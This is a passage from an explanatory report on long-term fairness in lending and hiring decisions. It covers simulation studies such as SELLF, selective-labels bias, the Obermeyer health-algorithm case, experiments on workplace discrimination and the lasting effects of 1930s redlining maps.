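The function f rises with the group's average wealth relative to the population's. In the sum, each past approval adds a short-lived boost and each refusal adds nothing. A group that falls behind in wealth or gets fewer loans therefore applies less often, which puts it further behind.

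A higher application rate among men is enough to make men's and women's wealth diverge, even if the lender treats all applicants alike by approving every application. Under that rule, men's average wealth grew ten times as much as women's over 3,000 episodes of 200 decision steps each.

Palit and colleagues then trained lenders to maximise

profit − γ × gap

where the gap is the difference between men and women either in true positive rates or in average wealth. The weight γ rises after an episode in which the gap is above a set limit and falls after one in which it isn't. The table compares the two targets for a learning method that takes into account how the population responds.

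| Result after 3,000 episodes | Equal true positive rates | Equal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, compared with a lender that ignores fairness | 99% | 17% |
| Men's lead in average wealth | $1.09 million | $72,000 |
| Men's gain in wealth, compared with women's | 4.0 times | 1.06 times |
| Loans per man and per woman | 318 and 80 | 243 and 227 |
| Men and women who never got a loan | 24% and 21% | 0% and 0% |

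The lender with the first target soon brought the true positive rates close together, and γ fell almost to zero. From then on, the lender behaved as though it had no fairness target, because the target was already met among the people who still applied. Around episode 220, men and women had gained equal amounts of wealth since the start, but after that men gained more. The share of women who got a loan in a given episode peaked at 5 to 7 per cent and then fell to about 2 per cent, while the share of men rose to 12 per cent.

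The wealth target kept affecting the lender because the gap reopened whenever men applied more. Men's gain fell to half of women's by episode 200, but it overtook women's around episode 1,235 and ended 6 per cent higher. Runs differed considerably, however, and the final wealth gap had a standard deviation of about $300,000. The version that kept two-thirds of the maximum profit used a fixed γ of 1.87.

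The results depend on how the target accounts for the gap between the groups, as well as on what it measures. When the lender tried to raise the wealth of whichever group was poorer, instead of penalising the gap, it made 790 loans per woman and 80 per man. When it tried to raise the lower of the two true positive rates, 26 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women never got a loan. When it tried to raise the sum of the two rates, the figures were 25 and 17 per cent.

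One weakness of the comparison is its definition of "creditworthy". Eutopia calculates true positive rates for people whose records predict an income above $50,000, not for people who would repay. Since women in the data have lower predicted incomes, a woman is less likely to count as creditworthy than a man with the same risk of default. Using repayment instead might have produced different numbers. But the lender that approved everybody would satisfy equal opportunity under either definition, and men still pulled far ahead under that lender.

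## What can data show about qualification rates and how decisions change them?

Palit and colleagues knew that the men and women in their simulation were equally good borrowers, because they had set the default risks themselves. A real bank has to estimate qualification rates from its own records, which contain no repayment outcome for anyone it refused. Even if it knew who would repay, it couldn't tell how its decisions had affected the qualification rates.

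### The borrowers a bank never sees

When Ashby and Barton are at 90 and 60 per cent and the threshold is 0, 98 per cent of the bank's borrowers in Ashby repay and 89 per cent of those in Barton. Its records therefore contain a gap of 9 points instead of 30. In general,

repayment rate among borrowers = s_g × TPR_g / (acceptance rate in group g)

The bank could close even the 9-point gap by raising its threshold in Barton to about 1.23. It would then make only 250 loans there, and 245 of those borrowers (again 98 per cent) would repay, but it would refuse 355 of Barton's 600 good borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to equalise outcomes among accepted applicants can learn to do this. Equal opportunity is even easier to satisfy on paper, because the true positive rate among accepted applicants is always 100 per cent and the measured gap is therefore zero whatever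 the bank does.

The obvious remedy is to predict whether each refused applicant would have repaid, and to use the predictions in place of the missing outcomes. For qualification rates, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that

estimated gap = true gap + (r_A × e_A − r_B × e_B)

Here r is the share of a town's applicants whom the bank refuses, and e is the average prediction error among them (predicted minus actual). The bank refuses 228 people in Ashby, 63 per cent of whom would have repaid, and 432 in Barton, 22 per cent of whom would have. Suppose its model predicts 36 per cent in both towns. The model gets the total right, at 240 good borrowers among 660 refusals, but it is 27 points too low in Ashby and 14 points too high in Barton. The estimated gap is

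30 − (0.228 × 26.8) − (0.432 × 14.1) = 30 − 6.1 − 6.1 = 17.8 points

| What the bank measures | Ashby | Barton | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True qualification rates | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Repayment among borrowers, threshold at 0 | 98% | 89% | 9 |
| Same, with predictions for refused applicants | 84% | 66% | 18 |
| Repayment among borrowers, stricter threshold in Barton | 98% | 98% | 0 |

The same prediction error shifts the estimated qualification rate more where the bank refuses more people. Overestimating the rate among refused applicants by 10 percentage points adds 2.3 points to Ashby's estimated rate and 4.3 to Barton's. The errors can also cancel, so that the bank estimates the gap between the two rates correctly even though both estimates are wrong.

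Employers who learn about a group of workers by hiring from it face a similar problem. *Experience-Based Discrimination*, a paper in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, models employers who are unsure how productive one group is. After a good experience they hire more of the group and find out if their opinion was too high, but after a bad one they hire fewer, so they learn less about the group and an opinion that is too low can last.

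### Lending in order to learn

If the estimated gap and the error term are each at most 2.5 points, the true gap is at most 5. The bank cannot observe its errors on people it refuses, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate those errors from past borrowers, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. If the bank once lent to a tenth of applicants with a certain score and now lends to none, each of those borrowers counts as ten applicants.

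This works only if everyone the bank might now refuse would have had some chance of a loan in the past. A bank that has always used a threshold of 0 has no data on borrowers with lower scores. To learn about them, it would have to make some loans it expects to lose money on. With an overall qualification rate of 75 per cent, an applicant who scores −0.5 has a 52 per cent chance of repaying, and lending to that person loses the bank about 90 on average.

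The SELLF algorithm uses reinforcement learning to train a lending policy alongside the model that predicts repayment. It penalises the policy when the estimated gap exceeds half the tolerance. It also penalises the policy for refusing people too unlike past borrowers, which pushes the lender to approve some applicants whose repayment is uncertain.

Three simulations tested SELLF with a tolerance of 5 points. Their starting populations came from American credit scores, COMPAS records and a Brazilian school-leaving exam. The table gives the gap in points on each simulation's fairness measure, averaged over time.

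| Method | Lending (true positive rates) | Bail (accuracy) | School places (qualification rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward only | 38 | 9 | 15 |
| Three methods that measured fairness among accepted people | 30 to 41 | 6 to 13 | 14 to 18 |
| Fairness method given everyone's true outcome | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| SELLF | 3 to 5 | 5 | 12 |

In the lending simulation, the methods that used data only on accepted people did little better than a lender that ignored fairness. SELLF came within the tolerance but earned roughly 40 per cent as much as the lender that pursued reward alone. Every lender began with 1,000, and SELLF ended with about 1,246, compared with about 1,625 for the reward-only lender.

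In the school simulation, the only one where the goal was equal qualification rates, every method failed to achieve it. Selecting a student for a preparatory programme raised the chance of passing the next exam, but so did passing the current one, and the chance fell with age. The method that knew every student's true result did no better than SELLF, so missing data cannot have been the main obstacle. Valdrighi and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong influence of students' starting points and the assumed dynamics, which reduced the effect of the decisions.

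### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Even a bank that knew every applicant's outcome could be recording the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that helped choose patients for a programme of extra care in the United States. Patients qualified, in this report's sense, if they were sick enough to need the programme, but the algorithm predicted how much their care would cost.

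Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. For the same population, this change in the predicted outcome reduced their measure of the bias by 84 per cent.

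In the towns, the rate that the bank records is

recorded rate = s × (share of qualified people recorded as qualified) + (1 − s) × (share of unqualified people recorded as qualified)

Suppose both towns have a true rate of 75 per cent, but payments from Barton arrive late because its only branch has closed, and the bank wrongly records a fifth of the good borrowers there as defaulters. Barton's recorded rate is then 60 per cent, and the bank sees a 15-point gap that doesn't exist. If Ashby's true rate were 60 per cent, the two recorded rates would be equal even though Barton's true rate was higher.

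SELLF does not protect against this, because it treats the outcomes of accepted applicants as correct. Feedback can also make the error persist. Patients who receive less care cost less, so an algorithm that predicts cost will then rank them as needing less care.

### Real data with invented responses

Most research on long-term fairness starts from a real dataset and simulates what happens next. Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as using "static real-world datasets with simulated dynamics". Neither the credit data nor the COMPAS records show how the qualifications of similar people changed after different decisions.

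Assumptions about how a refusal affects a person's credit score can vary a great deal. In the selective-labels experiment on credit scores, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves the score unchanged. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, the same three researchers assume that it lowers the score by 50 points. Both assumptions are reasonable to try, but we cannot determine from the credit data which is closer to the truth.

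Simulations are still useful. Researchers can use them to check whether a theorem about bell curves still holds for real score distributions, or whether an algorithm still works when predictions are imperfect. They can also test how much a conclusion depends on the assumed response to decisions, as Zhang and colleagues did with 125 sets of transition probabilities. But simulations can't show how qualification rates actually respond to decisions, because researchers build that response into them.

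Watching two real towns over time would not show whether loans affect qualification either. In the earlier transition example, a loan raises anyone's chance of being qualified next round by 30 percentage points, and the towns' qualification rates go from 90 and 60 per cent to 78 and 57. The same figures would appear if loans had no effect and, whatever the bank did, 85.2 per cent of qualified people stayed qualified and 14.8 per cent of unqualified people became qualified. The two explanations would give different figures only if the bank changed how it lends.

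| Effect of a loan | Next rates if the threshold stays at 0 | Next rates if the bank lends to everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance of being qualified by 30 points | 78% and 57% | 85% and 70% |
| None | 78% and 57% | 78% and 57% |

To learn what a decision does, researchers therefore need people who are alike except for how somebody treated them.

### Cashiers and their managers

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studies cashiers in 34 shops of a French grocery chain. New cashiers could not choose their shifts. A computer program assigned the shifts, so the same cashier worked under different managers on different days, more or less by chance. The study covers 204 cashiers and 4,371 working days. About 28 per cent of the cashiers had North African or sub-Saharan African names, which the researchers used to identify minority workers.

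The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person pairs North African names with words such as "incompetent". The researchers then compared how minority and majority cashiers' work changed from one manager to another. When the manager was one standard deviation more biased, minority cashiers were absent about 1 percentage point more often, against an average of 1.6 per cent. They also worked about 3 minutes less on days they came in, and scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, out of about 18.5.

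Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably had less to do with minority cashiers, who then made less effort. Minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers afterwards, and cashiers in general worked better under managers they remembered. The biased managers do not seem to have been openly hostile. Minority cashiers did not report that these managers disliked them, and said these managers were less likely to give them cleaning duties.

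On average, minority and majority cashiers performed equally well. Under unbiased managers, however, minority cashiers served 9 per cent more customers than majority cashiers. One explanation is that the chain expected minority recruits to do worse and hired only the stronger ones. An analyst who saw only the averages might conclude that the chain treated the two groups alike.

The study is good evidence that decision-makers' behaviour can alter the performance by which they judge people, but weaker evidence for any of the three response models. The effect appears from one day to the next, whereas the models concern qualifications that people carry into a later round. If biased managers had left minority cashiers with fewer skills, the design would not have detected it, because the cashiers would have brought the same skills to every shift. The effect seemed to grow over the six-month contract,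 but not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also had no data on who received a second contract.

### Green and purple workers

Laboratory experiments can follow people's choices over many rounds. Fryer, Goeree and Holt (2005), in *Experience-Based Discrimination* (which has the same title as the hiring model above), describe a classroom game based on Coate and Loury's model. Some students play employers, and the others play green or purple workers who decide whether to invest in a skill.

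*Discrimination* (Anderson, Fryer and Holt, 2005) describes an experiment in which purple workers had higher costs than green workers for the first ten rounds, after which the experimenters made the costs equal without telling anyone. In one session the early disadvantage lasted. Purple workers began investing more at once, but employers took about ten rounds to respond because they never learned whether the people they turned away had invested. Four of the six employers kept using colour, for instance by hiring green workers with poor test results but not purple ones. In another session, purple workers, to whom the new costs seemed low, overtook green workers and stayed ahead.

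History therefore sometimes mattered, but not in a predictable direction. The University of Virginia's page for the game, Veconlab's *Statistical Discrimination*, notes that classes also often see no colour effect. *Discrimination in the Labor Market* (De Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) likewise found no systematic discrimination when each employer considered one worker at a time. In that game, a job was worth 150 to the worker, investing cost between 0 and 100, and it raised the chance of a good test result from a quarter to three-quarters. Investing therefore paid for any worker whose cost was below 75, as long as employers hired on good results.

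Systematic discrimination did appear when workers of different colours competed for the same job. An employer with one applicant can hire from both groups if both usually invest, but an employer choosing between two equally good applicants has a reason to prefer the colour with the slightly better record every time, so small differences have large effects. Still, a substantial minority of employers refused to use colour when doing so would have been profitable, and the disfavoured workers kept investing at a fairly high rate, although the standard theory predicts that they would give up.

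Dianat and colleagues produced lasting discrimination more reliably with a simpler game that had no test and let everyone see how often each colour had invested and been hired. They ran 15 sessions with 268 people. Purple workers first faced higher costs than green workers, then equal costs, then a period when firms were subsidised to hire them, and finally equal costs again. The table shows how often green and purple workers invested.

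| Stage | Subsidy for 10 rounds | Subsidy for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Higher costs for purple workers | 90% and 7% | 88% and 5% |
| Equal costs | 86% and 50% | 83% and 75% |
| Subsidy for hiring purple workers | 76% and 65% | 74% and 88% |
| Subsidy removed | 80% and 48% | 80% and 67% |

After the shorter subsidy, the gap in investment returned almost to its former size. A third version paid firms so much that hiring a purple worker was always the profitable choice, and discrimination came back there too. Dianat and colleagues suggest that firms' beliefs changed slowly. Firms hired purple workers for the money without becoming much more confident that those workers had invested.

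They are more hopeful about the longer subsidy, which was followed by a smaller hiring gap. But the gap narrowed because firms hired green workers less often, 71 per cent of the time instead of 83. Firms hired purple workers 63 per cent of the time both before and after the subsidy.

These experiments support the investment model more than the imitation model. Purple workers' investment jumped as soon as the costs became equal, although they had hardly any purple investors to copy. In the experiment by Dianat and colleagues, 85 per cent of participants' choices were the best response to what they said they expected from the other side. The results also fit Coate and Loury's idea that identical groups can settle at different rates. The experiments do not test a shared classifier, because employers could always see a worker's colour.

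They also do not settle whether easier acceptance encourages effort. In the game that Dianat and colleagues used, the investment was most valuable to workers who were sure of a job, so the subsidy encouraged it. Dianat and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), where investing helped workers only by improving their test results, and people invested more after a hiring quota ended than while it was in force. Whether easier acceptance raised or lowered investment depended on what the job offered to someone with the skill.

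*Discrimination as Retaliation* (Wicker, 2025) reports experiments in Uganda and the United States in which people were more likely to discriminate against a group after they felt that its members had discriminated against them. This suggests another kind of feedback, in which unfair decisions lead to more unfair decisions even if nobody's qualifications change.

### Redlined neighbourhoods

Researchers have used the history of American mortgage lending to study effects that last decades. Between 1935 and 1940 a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, mapped 239 cities and graded their neighbourhoods from A (least risky for lenders) to D (most risky). It coloured the D areas red, and many people trace the word "redlining" to this. A neighbourhood's racial make-up often determined its grade.

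*The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) uses 149 of these maps and a century of census data to compare neighbours living a few blocks apart on opposite sides of a line. The two sides often differed before the maps existed, so the study also uses comparison boundaries with the same earlier differences and trends. As a further check, it compares cities of just over 40,000 people with slightly smaller ones, because the agency had meant to map only cities above that size.

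In the decades that followed, home ownership, house values and rents were lower on the lower-graded side. The maps could account for 15 to 30 per cent of the gap in home ownership between D and C neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980, and for 40 per cent of the gap in house values. They could also account for about half of the gaps along the borders between C and B neighbourhoods. Hardly any Black people lived in the B or C areas when the agency drew the maps, so the damage extended beyond places that were already segregated.

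Historians disagree about how many lenders saw the maps. Some lenders may have drawn similar maps of their own, with lines along slightly different streets. Aaronson and colleagues point out that if so, their estimates would understate the effect of redlining as a general practice.

The results are compatible with a transition model in which refusals do lasting harm. Many of the effects also weakened after 1970, as one would expect if lenders began to treat the areas more equally and the old disadvantage slowly faded. In the sealed towns of the imitation model, equal treatment would have left the ratio of the odds unchanged. But this is weak support, because Congress passed laws on fair housing, equal credit and lending to poor neighbourhoods between 1968 and 1977, and Aaronson and colleagues say that other causes undoubtedly contributed to the recovery.

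A bigger difficulty is that house values and home ownership don't measure repayment. A neighbourhood can also decline because better-off people leave, without any resident becoming a worse borrower. In *The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children*, Aaronson, Hartley and colleagues avoid this second problem by linking children in the 1940 census to tax records from the 1970s and to the 2000 census, wherever those children later lived. The linked records give income and schooling, which are closer to qualification than house prices are but still don't show who repaid a loan.

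### What a direct test would take

The lending that SELLF requires to learn about refused applicants could also show how a loan changes people. If the bank chose at random among applicants with a score of −0.5, it could compare the later qualifications of those who got loans and those who didn't. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30-point effect, it would need about 40 people in each group. For a 3-point effect it would need about 4,400 in each, more than twice the number of applicants in Ashby and Barton together. It would also have to find out how the refused applicants fared, perhaps from their other debts. If default harms borrowers, as it does in the 2018 lending model, these loans would leave some recipients worse off.

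Such an experiment would measure the transition probabilities but reveal little about imitation, because accepted and refused applicants in the same town have the same neighbours. Testing imitation would require varying the number of successful borrowers across many separate towns while keeping each resident's own prospects the same. Testing the investment model would require having lenders announce different standards in different towns before residents decided whether to qualify, then measuring qualification among all residents, including those who never applied.
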